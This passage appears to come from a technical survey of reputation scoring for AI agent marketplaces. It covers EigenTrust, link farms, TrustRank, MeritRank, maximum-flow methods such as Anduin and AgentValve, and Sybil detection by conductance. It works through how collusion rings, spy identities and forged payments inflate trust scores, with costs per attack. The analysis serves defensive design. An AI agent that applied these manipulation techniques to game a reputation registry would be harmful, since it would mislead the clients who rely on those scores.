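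Counts are also a fair guide to popularity. Ramji and colleagues checked how well each ranking predicted which new service 813 buyers would later start using. The usage count ranked the chosen service above a randomly selected alternative about 81% of the time, but ranked it first for only 3.7% of buyers. A count of how many buyers with a shared supplier had also paid the service ranked the chosen one first for 23.2%, but that count uses connections between buyers, so it is not flat.

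Popularity may be a poor guide to quality, however. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge three comments from each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook. The agents' karma had almost no correlation with the model's judgments (0.02), and the best and worst groups had nearly the same median karma, 116 and 117. A second model mostly agreed with the first. Two models can share a bias, and three comments are a small sample, but karma on that site was a poor predictor of the models' judgments.

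An average is also useful after a method has decided whose ratings to include. ERC-8004's summary function works this way, since the caller must supply a list of clients. If the caller lists only S, A, B and C, X has no ratings before C's mistake. Afterwards, X has a mean of 100 from one rating, and A has the same mean from two.

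## Scores that spread from trusted starting agents

In a network of seven agents, a caller can choose by hand whose ratings to count, but a registry has far too many raters for that. A family of methods instead calculates a weight for every agent. The caller names a few trusted agents, called seeds, and trust spreads from them to the agents they endorse, then to the agents those endorse, and so on. S had no influence under Jøsang and Ismail's weighting because nobody had endorsed it, but it has influence here because the caller chose it as a seed. A ring that no path of endorsements from S reaches has no influence.

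### How EigenTrust works

The best-known of these methods is EigenTrust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it to keep corrupt and mislabelled files out of file-sharing networks. Each peer $i$ keeps a tally $s_{ij}$ for every peer $j$ it has downloaded from, equal to the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. A malicious peer could report a tally of a million for its friends, so EigenTrust converts each peer's tallies into shares that add up to 1:

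$$m_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}.$$

In the example network, which uses ratings instead of tallies, S gives half of its trust to A and half to B, while B gives all of its trust to C. Nobody can gain influence by exaggerating, but the shares lose information. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a peer with a bad record and a peer that $i$ has never met both get a share of zero. An agent whose only endorsement is a 20 out of 100 passes on as much trust as one whose only endorsement is a 100.

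Let $M$ be the matrix of all these shares. The seed vector $p$ states how the observer divides the starting trust among the seeds, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. The scores $t$ are the solution of

$$t = (1-a)M^{\top}t + a\,p.$$

For a single agent $j$, this means

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i m_{ij}t_i + a\,p_j.$$

An agent's score is therefore $1-a$ times the trust that its endorsers pass to it, plus a fixed amount if it is a seed. The scores add up to 1. They also describe a random walk in which the walker returns to a seed with probability $a$ at each step and otherwise follows one of the current agent's endorsements. The score $t_j$ is the proportion of time the walker spends at $j$.

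A computer finds the scores by repeating the calculation. Suppose $a = 0.15$ and all the trust starts at S. After one round, S has 0.15 and A and B have 0.425 each. After two rounds, C leads with 0.542 because A and B both endorse it. After three, A leads with 0.524 because C gives A all its trust. The swings shrink by about 40% a round. After about fifteen rounds, the scores settle at 0.331 for A, 0.204 for B, 0.314 for C and 0 for X, Y and Z. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

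PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998 for ranking web pages, uses the same equation with $p$ spread evenly over all pages. An even spread would not work here because X, Y and Z would receive 3/7 of the starting trust between them and keep it. Each would score 0.143, more than B's 0.121, without an endorsement from anyone outside the ring. Personalised PageRank lets each observer choose the seeds, so the scores depend on the observer. EigenTrust also uses seeds, but everyone in the network shares the same ones and sees the same scores.

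### The file-sharing experiments of 2003

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations of roughly a hundred peers, three of them seeds. One group of attackers always served bad files and formed a closed circle in which each gave all of its trust to the next, much like a self-attestation ring. When these attackers made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad if peers chose their sources at random, but only about 10% were bad if peers chose by EigenTrust score. The researchers attributed most of the remaining bad downloads to honest peers who shared bad files by mistake, and noted that without seeds, the circle would have greatly raised its members' scores.

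The circle failed because its members gave honest peers no reason to endorse them. Attackers who served good files part of the time did better. They did the most damage when half of their files were good, which made 28% of all downloads bad. Other attackers divided the work. Some, whom the paper calls spies, served only good files, earned endorsements from honest peers and passed all of their trust to partners who served bad files. This group had to serve about 400 good files to cause 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker mixed good and bad files.

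These are simulations of a small network in which a peer could tell a bad file from a good one after downloading it. A client may find it harder to judge an agent's legal translation, and honest agents would then endorse attackers more often than the simulated peers did.

### What one mistaken endorsement is worth

X can act as a spy in the example network because C endorses it and it passes all of its trust to Y and Z. With S as the only seed and $a = 0.15$, the scores change as follows.

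| Agent | Before C's mistake | After C's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| A | 0.331 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.204 | 0.119 |
| C | 0.314 | 0.157 |
| X | 0 | 0.179 |
| Y and Z, each | 0 | 0.132 |
| Ring in total | 0 | 0.444 |

X now outranks every honest agent. Y and Z outrank A and B, even though the seed endorses A and B directly and no honest agent has endorsed Y or Z.

The cause is that trust enters the ring but hardly leaves it. Let $x$ be the trust that honest agents direct at the ring in each round. C divides its 0.157 equally between A and X, so $x$ is about 0.078. The ring endorses no outsiders, so in each round it keeps the trust it already had, adds $x$, and loses only the fraction $a$ that returns to the seeds. Its total $T$ settles where

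$$T = (1-a)(T+x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{1-a}{a}\,x.$$

With $a = 0.15$ the multiplier is $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.67$, which turns an inflow of 0.078 into 0.444.

The number of fake identities does not appear in this formula, so adding a hundred more would not raise the ring's total. X does need at least one partner, because EigenTrust sends the trust of an agent that endorses nobody back to the seeds. X would score 0.107 alone, less than any honest agent, and 0.240 with a single partner that endorses it back.

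The multiplier is not a sign of fraud, because an honest group can have it too. Before C mistakenly endorsed X, A, B and C received 0.15 of trust from S, which is outside their group, and endorsed no outsiders. Together they held $5.67 \times 0.15 = 0.85$. C's endorsement let trust flow out of the honest group and into X's group, which endorsed no outsiders.

C's mistake did so much harm partly because C had endorsed only one other agent, so X received half of C's trust. The original EigenTrust counts completed transactions, so if A had done fifty good jobs for C and X had done one, X would have received 1/51 of C's trust. A registry that records only one rating per client, however long the client and agent have worked together, lacks this protection.

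### Link farms and TrustRank

Web spammers have long exploited the same multiplier. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, analysed link farms, which are groups of pages that a spammer builds to raise one target page's PageRank. The spammer may also obtain a few links from real sites, for instance by posting on an unmoderated bulletin board. The paper calls the trust that arrives through these links leakage, $\lambda$. In an optimal farm, $k$ boosting pages link only to the target, the target links back to them, and all the outside links point to the target. With $c = 1-a$ and $N$ pages on the web, the target's score is

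$$\frac{1}{1-c^2}\left[c\lambda + \frac{(1-c)(ck+1)}{N}\right].$$

The $k$ term exists because PageRank gives every page a little starting trust. If only seeds have starting trust, that term disappears and adding boosting pages doesn't raise the target's score. But the leakage term remains, and at $c = 0.85$ the target's score alone is about 3.06 times the farm's leakage. In the example network, X could therefore raise its score from 0.179 to 0.240 by having Y and Z endorse only X.

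Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also calculated what happens when spammers link their farms together, still with PageRank's even spread. They used ten farms, each with between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages. When every target linked to every other target, all ten scores rose, and the smallest farm gained most. When the targets linked in a single circle, the largest farm lost score, and they remark that its owner might leave or charge the others for staying. So a ring of separate principals can raise every member's score, but whether it does depends on who endorses whom.

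The multiplier has also been used to detect collusion. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that divides a group's total score by the trust it receives from outside, and treats a ratio near $1/a$ as evidence of collusion. For X, Y and Z the ratio is $0.444/0.067$, or about 6.67, which equals $1/0.15$. But A, B and C had the same ratio before C's mistake. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give weblogs that often cite each other as a real example of innocent pages with this pattern.

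*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, by Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, applied seeds to web search. An expert judged a small set of sites, and TrustRank then spread trust along links from the good ones. According to the abstract, reprinted by Search Engine Watch under the same title, fewer than 200 seed sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web.

A later scheme compares the two kinds of score by calculating each site's ordinary PageRank, then recalculating it with starting trust only for known good sites. A site that loses most of its score in the second calculation probably depended on boosting pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that the scheme flagged 25,000 of 31 million sites, and that about 95% of those flagged were targets of very large farms. They give no figure for the farms it missed. Trust that comes from a real endorsement survives in the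 second calculation, so the comparison is better at exposing manufactured pages than at exposing a mistake like C's.

### Decay with distance and through a single link

The multiplier $(1-a)/a$ falls from 5.67 at $a = 0.15$ to 1.5 at $a = 0.4$. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) calls this transitivity decay, because trust weakens with each endorsement it passes through. *Web3Recommend* (2023), a decentralised recommendation system, adopted the same method. At $a = 0.4$ the ring's share in the example falls from 0.444 to 0.114, and X scores 0.061, below A, B and C, which all score more than 0.15.

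The drawback of a larger $a$ is that trust doesn't spread as far. After five endorsements, about 44% of the trust from a seed remains at $a = 0.15$, but only 8% at $a = 0.4$. An honest specialist five steps from the seed then scores almost the same as a stranger, while the seed's own contacts score well regardless of the quality of their work.

MeritRank adds a second penalty, called connectivity decay, for agents that the seed can reach only through one intermediary. The method follows many random walks from the seed to an agent and finds the intermediary that the largest proportion of them pass through. If that proportion reaches a threshold, the method multiplies the agent's score by $1-\beta$. Every walk from S to X passes through C, so setting $\beta = 0.5$ would reduce X's score from 0.061 to about 0.031. By this formula, $\beta = 1$ reduces such scores to zero and $\beta = 0$ leaves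 them unchanged, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two.

Whether C is penalised depends on the threshold. Walks can reach C through either A or B, so a threshold of 100% would spare C. But at $a = 0.4$ about 72% of the walks that reach C go through B, so a threshold of 70% would penalise C as well. An honest newcomer with one endorser always looks the same as X. X can also avoid the penalty by persuading a second honest agent to endorse it.

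Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on almost three years of activity in the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation whose members govern a cryptocurrency by vote. The graph had 2,057 users and 35,853 edges, weighted by likes, replies and votes. Each week the researchers linked an artificial seed to the ten users with the highest reputation. They made one of these ten the attacker and repeatedly added fake identities. Transitivity decay limited the attacker's gain, and connectivity decay reduced it further while distorting other users' scores less. Scores based on random walks resisted the attack better than those based on maximum flow.

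A method can limit an attacker's gain and still allow a large one. Nasrulin and colleagues call a method Sybil tolerant if the reputation of the fake identities, divided by the reputation the attacker earned through honest work, stays below some constant no matter how many identities the attacker adds. For a closed ring, that constant is about $1/a$, which is 6.7 at $a = 0.15$ and 2.5 at $a = 0.4$.

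They also found that reducing the weight of old feedback, which many designers regard as a safeguard, made the attack more profitable, because new feedback then counts for more and an attacker can create new identities every week. The attacker gained least when old feedback kept its full weight.

### Separate scores for separate topics

C endorsed X for one job, but EigenTrust passes on C's whole reputation, so if the job was invoicing, X gains standing as a translator too. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) proposes giving each agent a list of numbers instead of a single score, so an agent can have a high reputation in medicine and a low one in finance. An endorsement passes on only the part of the endorser's reputation that matches the subject of the interaction. C's mistake would then help the ring in invoicing but not in translation.

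Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 artificial agents in eight fields, measuring the proportion of the top five search results whose field matched the query (precision at five). Precision was 78% without an attack. It stayed at 78% when two finance agents endorsed each other and sent many requests to leading agents in other fields, fell to 74% when two medical agents did something similar within medicine, and rose to 80% with a ring of five finance agents.

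That increase exposes a problem with the measure. A search for a finance agent that returned all five members of the ring would count as perfectly precise, because they are finance agents. The test measures whether an attack pushes agents from the wrong field into the results, not how much trust the ring collects. The paper also describes no attack in which an honest agent endorses the attackers, so its results are little help in judging mistakes like C's. Trust loses 15% at each step, which Seliuchenko argues makes a ring harmless. The loss keeps the total finite, but the sum $1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \dots$ is 6.67, the same amplification as in a link farm.

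TrustFlow also takes its starting trust from sources other than seeds: an agent's public content, weighted by how much others engage with it, and outside signals such as the authority of the agent's website. The formula multiplies the outside signals by up to 6.67 in the final total. An owner who can fake these signals does not need an endorsement from an honest agent.

Dividing trust by topic leaves less evidence for each score. In Seliuchenko's tests, the amount of data mattered more than the choice of formula. Increasing the number of interactions with a known subject from 70 to 156 raised precision from 68% to 78%. With 156 interactions, the average agent had 3.1 incoming links. By comparison, rated agents on Ethereum have an average of two ratings each across all topics.

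### Choosing the seeds

Whoever chooses the seeds affects the accuracy of the scores and also determines which agents can have any trust at all. A marketplace operator that chooses them for everyone takes on part of the role of Douceur's central authority, though it has to vet only a handful of agents instead of every newcomer. If each client chooses its own seeds, no operator has that power. But a client that knows only two agents will see a small part of the network, and an agent's owner can no longer quote a single score to all customers.

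A captured seed gives a ring trust directly. If the ring's members hold a fraction $q$ of the seed vector, the earlier equation becomes

$$T = q + \frac{1-a}{a}\,x,$$

so an adversary who controls one of ten equally weighted seeds gets 10% of all trust without deceiving any honest agent. Kamvar and colleagues warned that no seed may belong to a malicious group, and suggested using very few, such as the network's designers. Fewer seeds are easier to vet, but each is worth more to an attacker. If every seed has the same chance of capture, say 5%, the expected loss from $q$ is 5% of all trust whether there is one seed or a hundred. The difference is that one seed can lose everything at once, while a hundred will usually lose a little.

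A small seed set may also miss whole fields. *Topical TrustRank* raises this objection to TrustRank, since the web has good pages on many topics outside a narrow seed set. If all the seeds in an agent marketplace work in finance, competent medical agents may score near zero because no chain of endorsements connects the two fields. Choosing the highest-scoring agents as seeds, as in the MakerDAO experiment, avoids manual selection, but an agent that has already inflated its score can then become a seed.

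New agents have a score of zero, the same as X, Y and Z before C's mistake. Zero means that no trust has reached the agent, so a client should read it as "unknown", not "bad". To give newcomers a chance, Kamvar and colleagues reserved 10% of downloads for peers with a score of zero. They pointed out that an attacker could flood this group with thousands of identities and discard each after it sent one bad file, so honest newcomers would rarely be chosen. They proposed making each new identity harder to create, for example by requiring the solution to a puzzle that computers could not solve. A registry of software agents would need some other barrier, such as a fee or a deposit.

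Newcomers also cause a technical difficulty, because many of them have not endorsed anyone. Graph theorists call such an agent a dangling node, and the formula needs a rule for where its trust goes next. EigenTrust sends it to the seeds. In a small network, this can make the scores swing widely before they settle. Suppose the seed S endorses A, A endorses B, and B endorses nobody. B's trust returns to S, and the three form a loop. With $a = 0.15$, S has 0.76 after three rounds and 0.24 after four. The swings shrink by 15% a round, and after about forty rounds the scores of S, A and B are within a thousandth of 0.389, 0.330 and 0.281. A programmer who works through only eight rounds by hand could easily conclude that the scores never settle, but the swings would continue forever only if $a = 0$.

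A common alternative from web ranking is to divide a dangling node's trust equally among all agents. The swings then die out sooner, but the ring gets trust without any endorsement from an honest agent. Suppose C in the example network had never endorsed anyone. Under EigenTrust's rule, X, Y and Z would have no trust, while under equal division they would together hold 0.425 of the total. Adding identities would also increase the ring's share again, since each would receive an equal part of C's trust. With enough of them, that share would approach 0.59. A computer can run forty rounds on a network of a few dozen agents in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to accept that risk for speed.

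## Limiting what fake identities can gain: the impossibility result and maximum flow

Seeds limit how much trust a ring can collect, but extra identities can still help their creator. Under EigenTrust, X more than doubled its score by adding one fake partner. A scoring rule is Sybilproof if creating extra identities cannot improve the creator's result. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) defined this property for trust graphs and proved that a large class of rules cannot have it. The paper also gave conditions under which other rules can, and recent designs for agent markets use one such rule, maximum flow.

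### Why copying the graph defeats symmetric rules

The rules that fail are the symmetric ones. Traupman, who has studied defences against Sybil attacks, calls a reputation symmetric if relabelling the nodes leaves it unchanged, so that only an agent's position in the graph matters. The mean, the count and PageRank with an even spread are symmetric. EigenTrust is not symmetric, because it treats S as a seed but would not do the same for another agent in the same position.

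Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), distinguish two ways an adversary can gain from multiple identities. The slides draw on a textbook chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*. The adversary gains in value if one of its identities gets a higher score than its single identity had. It gains in rank if one of its identities catches up with or overtakes an agent that was ahead of it. The adversary can divide the endorsements it has received from outsiders among its identities, but it cannot add to them.

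In the proof of the impossibility result, the adversary copies the whole graph. Suppose a symmetric rule ranks C above X in the example network. X's owner registers seven new identities, S′, A′, B′, C′, X′, Y′ and Z′, and has them repeat every endorsement in the original. For example, S′ endorses A′ and B′. If every agent swapped names with its copy, the graph would be the same, so a symmetric rule must give C and C′ the same score. X's owner controls C′ and has therefore matched C's score without any new endorsement from outside.

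The same argument applies to every symmetric rule except one that gives everyone the same score, which is useless. The theorem is about rank because a symmetric rule can stop fake identities from raising their owner's score. For instance, it could let endorsements earn each agent less than one point in total and deduct a point from everyone for each identity in the network. Each fake would then lower its owner's score but could still improve the owner's rank.

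Copying a registry of 170,000 agents would take 170,000 new identities, but an adversary may need far fewer to gain an advantage. According to a stronger theorem in Loiseau's slides, no symmetric rule is safe in rank even if each adversary can add only one identity.

The theorem rules out building a useful, Sybilproof ranking from the endorsements alone, without first deciding whom to trust. Scores can still be public. If all clients use the same seeds, they all see the same scores, and the rule is still not symmetric.

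### Maximum flow and minimum cut

Maximum flow treats each endorsement as a pipe with a limited capacity. An agent's score is the most that S can send to it through all the pipes at once. Formally, a flow assigns each edge an amount $f(u,v)$ between 0 and the edge's capacity $c(u,v)$, and every agent on the way passes on exactly what it receives:

$$\sum_u f(u,v) = \sum_w f(v,w).$$

Let every endorsement in the example have capacity 1. A computer can find the maximum flow from S to C by adding one path at a time and rerouting earlier flow when necessary. Suppose it begins with S → A → B → C. This path fills B's endorsement of C, so a second unit sent from S to B can't reach C unless the first is rerouted. Because A also endorses C, the computer can send the first unit straight from A to C, which frees B's endorsement for the second. Two units now reach C, which is the maximum because S endorses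 only two agents.

The two endorsements by S form a cut, a set of edges whose removal would leave no path from S to C. All flow to C crosses this cut, so it cannot exceed the cut's total capacity. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. A, B and C each have a flow of 2, and S's two endorsements are a smallest cut for all three.

After C's mistake, X, Y and Z each have a flow of 1. C's endorsement of X is the only way into the ring, so that one edge is a cut. The ring could add ten thousand identities that all endorse each other, but those edges would lie behind the cut, so no member's flow would rise above 1. After the same mistake, EigenTrust ranked X above every honest agent, while maximum flow ranks the whole ring below the honest agents.

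This advantage depends on the number of mistakes. If B also endorsed X, two units could reach X, one through C and one through B. Two units could also reach either Y or Z, since X can send one directly and the other through the third ring member. The ring would then tie with the honest agents.

### Gains in value and gains in rank

Cheng and Friedman's general form covers rules that assign a value to paths from a seed and then combine the values. Such a rule prevents gains in value from fake identities if lengthening a path never raises its value and splitting an endorsement into several parallel ones never raises their combined value.

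A path from the seed to a fake identity must first enter the owner's group through an endorsement from outside, which the owner could have received with a single identity. Any further steps within the group only lengthen the path, and spreading the incoming endorsements over several identities only divides them. Maximum flow has both properties, and Loiseau lists it as safe against gains in value. EigenTrust is not, because a random walker can circle between X and a fake partner, and each return to X adds to X's score.

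Under maximum flow, an owner can still raise an agent's rank by lowering a competitor's score. Suppose S endorses agent D with capacity 2 and agent E with capacity 1, and D endorses E with capacity 2. D scores 2 and E scores 3. D's owner then registers a second identity and moves D's endorsement of E to it. Nobody endorses the second identity, so no flow passes through it to E. E's score falls to 1, while D's stays at 2, so D now ranks above E. Withdrawing the endorsement would have had the same effect on the scores, but the second identity lets the owner appear to support E.

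PathRank, which appears in the same slides, is safe against both kinds of gain. It scores an agent by the shortest path from the seed, and stronger endorsements count as shorter steps. An owner can harm a competitor only if the competitor's best path runs through the owner's identities, which means the competitor already ranked lower. With equal endorsements, A and B are one step from S, C is two, X is three, and Y and Z are four.

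PathRank achieves that safety by looking at only one path, so it ignores other evidence of trust. An agent with ten independent endorsers may score no better than an agent with one. If A, rather than C, had endorsed X by mistake, X would tie with C at two steps, although both A and B endorse C. Maximum flow would still rank C ahead.

### Anduin: capacities based on payments

An endorsement takes almost no effort to write, so it is hard to decide how much capacity to give it. Ramji and colleagues base capacity on the amount of money that changed hands. Their system, Anduin, builds a graph from 66 million x402 payments that 162,882 buyers made to 50,390 providers between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

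Every edge in this graph joins a buyer to a provider. To find candidates for a buyer, Anduin starts with the providers the buyer already pays, which the paper calls known providers. It then finds other buyers who pay those providers, called co-users, and looks at what else those co-users buy.

The cost of forging an edge depends on who is at each end. A payment from an adversary's fake buyer to its own provider costs only the transaction fee, about $0.017, because the adversary gets the money back. A payment from a fake buyer to an honest provider costs the full amount plus the fee. The adversary cannot forge a payment from an honest buyer.

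A rule that ignores these differences is cheap to manipulate. If it counts co-users, a fake buyer qualifies by paying a known provider any amount. If it adds up what co-users spent on a candidate, one fake buyer can make a tiny payment to a known provider and then send a large sum to its owner's service.

Ramji and colleagues propose three ratings that account for both payments. Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid that provider and the candidate $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each.

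- Plain maximum flow gives the candidate a score of 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4.
- The summed rating gives each co-user a separate copy of the buyer's $4. The co-users contribute 4 and 1, so the score is 5.
- The amplified rating puts the copies into a common pool. Two copies make $8, and the first co-user can draw on all of it, so the score is 8.

Under the paper's assumptions, if fake buyers pay a total of $m$ dollars to the buyer's known providers, no provider that the adversary owns can score more than $m$ on any of the three ratings, however many fake buyers there are. With plain flow, a score also cannot exceed what the buyer has spent. The summed and amplified ratings do not have this second limit, so that agreement between several co-users can count for more.

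The researchers tested these ratings with the same prediction test as the usage count, based on 90 days of payments up to 21 June 2026. They also calculated how much an adversary would have to spend to rank its own provider first. The table uses payment amounts that include fees.

| Rating | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of first place for the largest buyer |
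|---|---|---|---|
| Co-user count | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $289 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |

The amplified rating did best with logarithms of the amounts, ranking the next provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for the usage count. The simple co-user count was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate, a difference of about three buyers. The amplified rating's real advantage is that it raised the cost of an attack from 0.9% of the 813 buyers' combined spending to 20%.

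Even so, $8,259 is about $10 a buyer. For the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, first place cost $291, so one successful fraud could repay the adversary many times over. Lower places cost less, and reaching the top 25 for every buyer took $554 under the amplified rating and $50 under the co-user count. The cost of first place depends on how well the best honest candidate scores, so it will be low in a field with little honest business.

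The number of days on which a buyer paid a provider predicted the next provider better than any measure of the amount paid, ranking the correct one first 25.5% of the time. An adversary can forge that record only by waiting, but the researchers left it out of the attack test because they could not put a price on a day of waiting.

One assumption behind the limit of $m$ dollars is that no honest co-user has ever paid the adversary's provider. The adversary may be able to break this assumption by having the provider do some jobs honestly, like the spies in the EigenTrust experiments. Each dollar the provider earns from honest co-users can then raise its score by up to a dollar, and the adversary receives that dollar instead of spending it.

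The proof also assumes that the adversary owns none of the providers the buyer already pays. Suppose the buyer once paid X $5, and X's owner wants to promote Y. The owner creates 1,000 fake buyers, each of which pays $5 to X and $5 to Y. The owner gets all the money back and pays about $34 in fees. Plain flow still limits Y to a score of 5, but the summed and amplified ratings both give it 5,000. The two ratings that predict well are therefore unsafe once a buyer has tried one of the adversary's services.

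Payments to honest providers may also cost the adversary less than $m$, because it may have a use for the service it gets in return.

The test covered only a small part of the market, since just 813 of 136,646 buyers went on to pay an established provider that was new to them within 30 days. These purchases are also weak evidence of quality, because the buyers may have been disappointed. The researchers all did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin used to settle most x402 payments. Circle could benefit if marketplaces relied on payment records, and no independent group has yet repeated the test.

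### AgentValve: one limit for all fake identities together

Maximum flow limits the score of each fake identity, but not their combined score. X, Y and Z each score 1, and a thousand more identities could do the same. This may be why scores based on random walks did better than maximum flow in the MakerDAO experiment, which added up the reputation of all the fake identities. The lack of a combined limit also matters to a client that hires many agents. If C's endorsement of X has a capacity of $1, checking each agent separately would let S pay $1 each to X, Y and Z, and lose $3.

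Post, Shah and Mislove proposed Bazaar in 2011 to address a similar problem in online marketplaces. Bazaar linked users who had completed successful deals with each other and flagged a purchase as risky if its price exceeded the maximum flow between buyer and seller. It also set aside the capacity behind each purchase until the outcome was known, and removed that capacity if the buyer reported fraud.

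*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) adapts this method to payments between agents. In a single step, a program on a blockchain checks that the paths from payer to recipient have enough free capacity, transfers the money and reserves the capacity. When S pays X $1, the program reserves $1 on S's endorsement of A, A's endorsement of C and C's endorsement of X. This leaves no free capacity on the only edge into the ring, so payments to Y and Z have to wait.

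S then reports the result. A good report releases the reserved capacity and creates a direct edge from S to X worth $1. A neutral report only releases the capacity. A bad report destroys the reserved capacity, so A and C lose influence for having led S to X. If S does not report before a deadline, the program treats the result as neutral.

At any moment, the amount that honest agents stand to lose to the adversary is therefore no more than the total capacity of the edges that lead from honest agents to the adversary's identities:

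$$F_H(t) \le C_t(H, A),$$

where $H$ is the set of honest agents and $A$ the adversary's. Adding identities to $A$ does not raise this limit.

A dishonest buyer could abuse bad reports by paying honest agents and then complaining, which would destroy capacity that honest agents need. AgentValve requires such a buyer to have made earlier payments to honest agents and reported them as good. It also limits the number of edges in a path. With a limit of six edges, each dollar the buyer pays to honest agents can destroy at most five dollars of capacity between them.

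Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake identities to a graph built from Ethereum transactions, and the possible loss stayed the same. The possible loss grew in proportion to the number of fake identities under rules that counted good reports or added up their value. Both results follow from how the rules work, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software's behavior matches the proof.

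The limit caps losses at any one moment, but not over time. X could do ten $1 jobs for C, which would raise the capacity of C's edge from $1 to $11, and then accept $11 for a job it never does. A client that cannot recognise a bad translation might also fail to report it before the deadline, in which case the capacity would return and X could cheat the client again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

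Cost is another obstacle. Approving a payment over a single edge costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. The system therefore makes more sense for large payments than for one-cent requests, at least on Ethereum.

### Agents with no path from a seed

A client must also decide how to treat agents that no flow reaches. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) takes the strictest approach and assigns them zero trust. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and the task force has not adopted it.

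In TrustChain, both parties to an interaction sign a record of it. The draft calculates an agent's trust from these records as

$$\min\left(\frac{F}{3},1\right) \times I \times \min\left(\frac{n}{5},1\right),$$

where $F$ is the maximum flow from the seeds as a share of all the flow they can send out, $I$ is the share of the agent's own record that passes checks for tampering, and $n$ is the number of partners it has dealt with. A group that deals only with itself can have a flawless record and many partners, but its $F$ is zero, so its trust is zero too.

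An adversary that gets past this barrier can supply the five partners itself, since the formula does not depend on whether they are trustworthy. The barrier itself may be easy to get past, because each party's signature adds an edge from that party to the other. If X buys something from C, C's signature on the sale creates an edge from C to X. In AgentValve, by contrast, receiving a payment creates no capacity towards the payer.

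The formula also appears to contain a mistake. According to the draft, the 3 is the number of independent paths an agent needs for full credit, but $F$ is a share, so it cannot exceed 1. As written, the formula gives non-seed agents a score of at most 1/3, so a client that required 0.5 would reject all of them.

Iftode concedes that honest agents in isolated clusters may have low flow, and two competent newcomers who have worked only for each other would have none. In Anduin's test, 9.3% of buyers next chose a provider that no route had reached, even though the test included only providers with at least two customers. A buyer that has never paid anyone gets no scores.

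Payments can also fail between connected agents. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments between pairs of agents in their Ethereum graph. A path existed for every pair, but in 44 cases the paths could not carry the amount, which was never more than about 0.005 ether. Limits on the length and number of paths caused further refusals, and 50 of the 100 payments were approved under the loosest settings. The Ethereum graph had about 1.5 edges per agent. In artificial graphs with six edges per agent, almost every payment was approved under similar settings, so fewer payments may fail if the market becomes denser.

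AgentValve lets a new provider buy capacity by paying a fee that it cannot recover. A seed with room in its budget then extends the same amount of capacity to the provider. For example, a translator who wants clients to be able to pay $5 must first pay a $5 fee. Each dollar of capacity that a ring buys this way also costs it a dollar, but the fee burdens honest agents with little money too.

Agents that do have a path often tie. A, B and C all score 2 because S has only two endorsements to send flow through, and good work for other agents cannot raise any of them to 3. In Anduin's test, plain flow produced ties for 78% of buyers, which helps explain why it so rarely ranked the next provider first. Ramji and colleagues broke the ties at random. The summed and amplified ratings separate more candidates, but only by dropping the limit that protects a buyer who has already dealt with the adversary.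 A client that wants to keep this protection can use plain flow, as Bazaar did, to decide how much money to risk on an agent, and then use price or a trial job to choose among the agents that qualify.

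## Separating honest and fake regions by the few links between them

Maximum flow limits what a ring can gain, but it does not identify the ring's members. A related family of methods tries to identify them by looking for a large group of identities with only a few links to everyone else. Researchers developed these methods for social networks, where a link is a friendship that both people have accepted, so it has no direction.

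The methods depend on four assumptions. An adversary can create any number of links between fake identities. Attack edges are scarce, because each one requires an honest person to befriend a fake identity. The honest region is well connected, so cutting a few links would not split it into large parts. The observer knows at least one honest identity, which serves as the seed. If all four hold, the only place where just a few links join large parts of the graph is between the honest and fake regions, and the side containing the seed is the honest one.

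### Conductance and mixing time

Conductance measures how narrow the passage out of a group is. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), a survey of these methods, define the conductance of a group $R$ as

$$\varphi(R)=\frac{|\mathrm{cut}(R)|}{\mathrm{vol}(R)},$$

where $\mathrm{cut}(R)$ is the set of links between a member and an outsider, and $\mathrm{vol}(R)$ adds up the members' degrees, or numbers of links. If someone has wandered at random inside the group for a long time, $\varphi(R)$ is the probability that the next step leads out of it. The conductance of a whole graph with $|E|$ links is the lowest value for any group that has at most half of the total volume:

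$$\varphi(G)=\min_{\mathrm{vol}(R)\le |E|}\varphi(R).$$

The example network has thirteen endorsements, including C's mistake. Suppose a walker can follow each one in either direction. X then has degree 5 and Y and Z have degree 4, which gives the ring a volume of 13. S, A, B and C have degrees 2, 4, 3 and 4, which also add up to 13. Only one link joins the two groups, so each has a conductance of 1/13. The honest group on its own has a much higher conductance of 3/5, because even its weakest division, between {S, B} and {A, C}, cuts three links. The network therefore has two well-connected regions joined by a single link, but these numbers don't show which region is honest, so we can identify it only by deciding to trust S.

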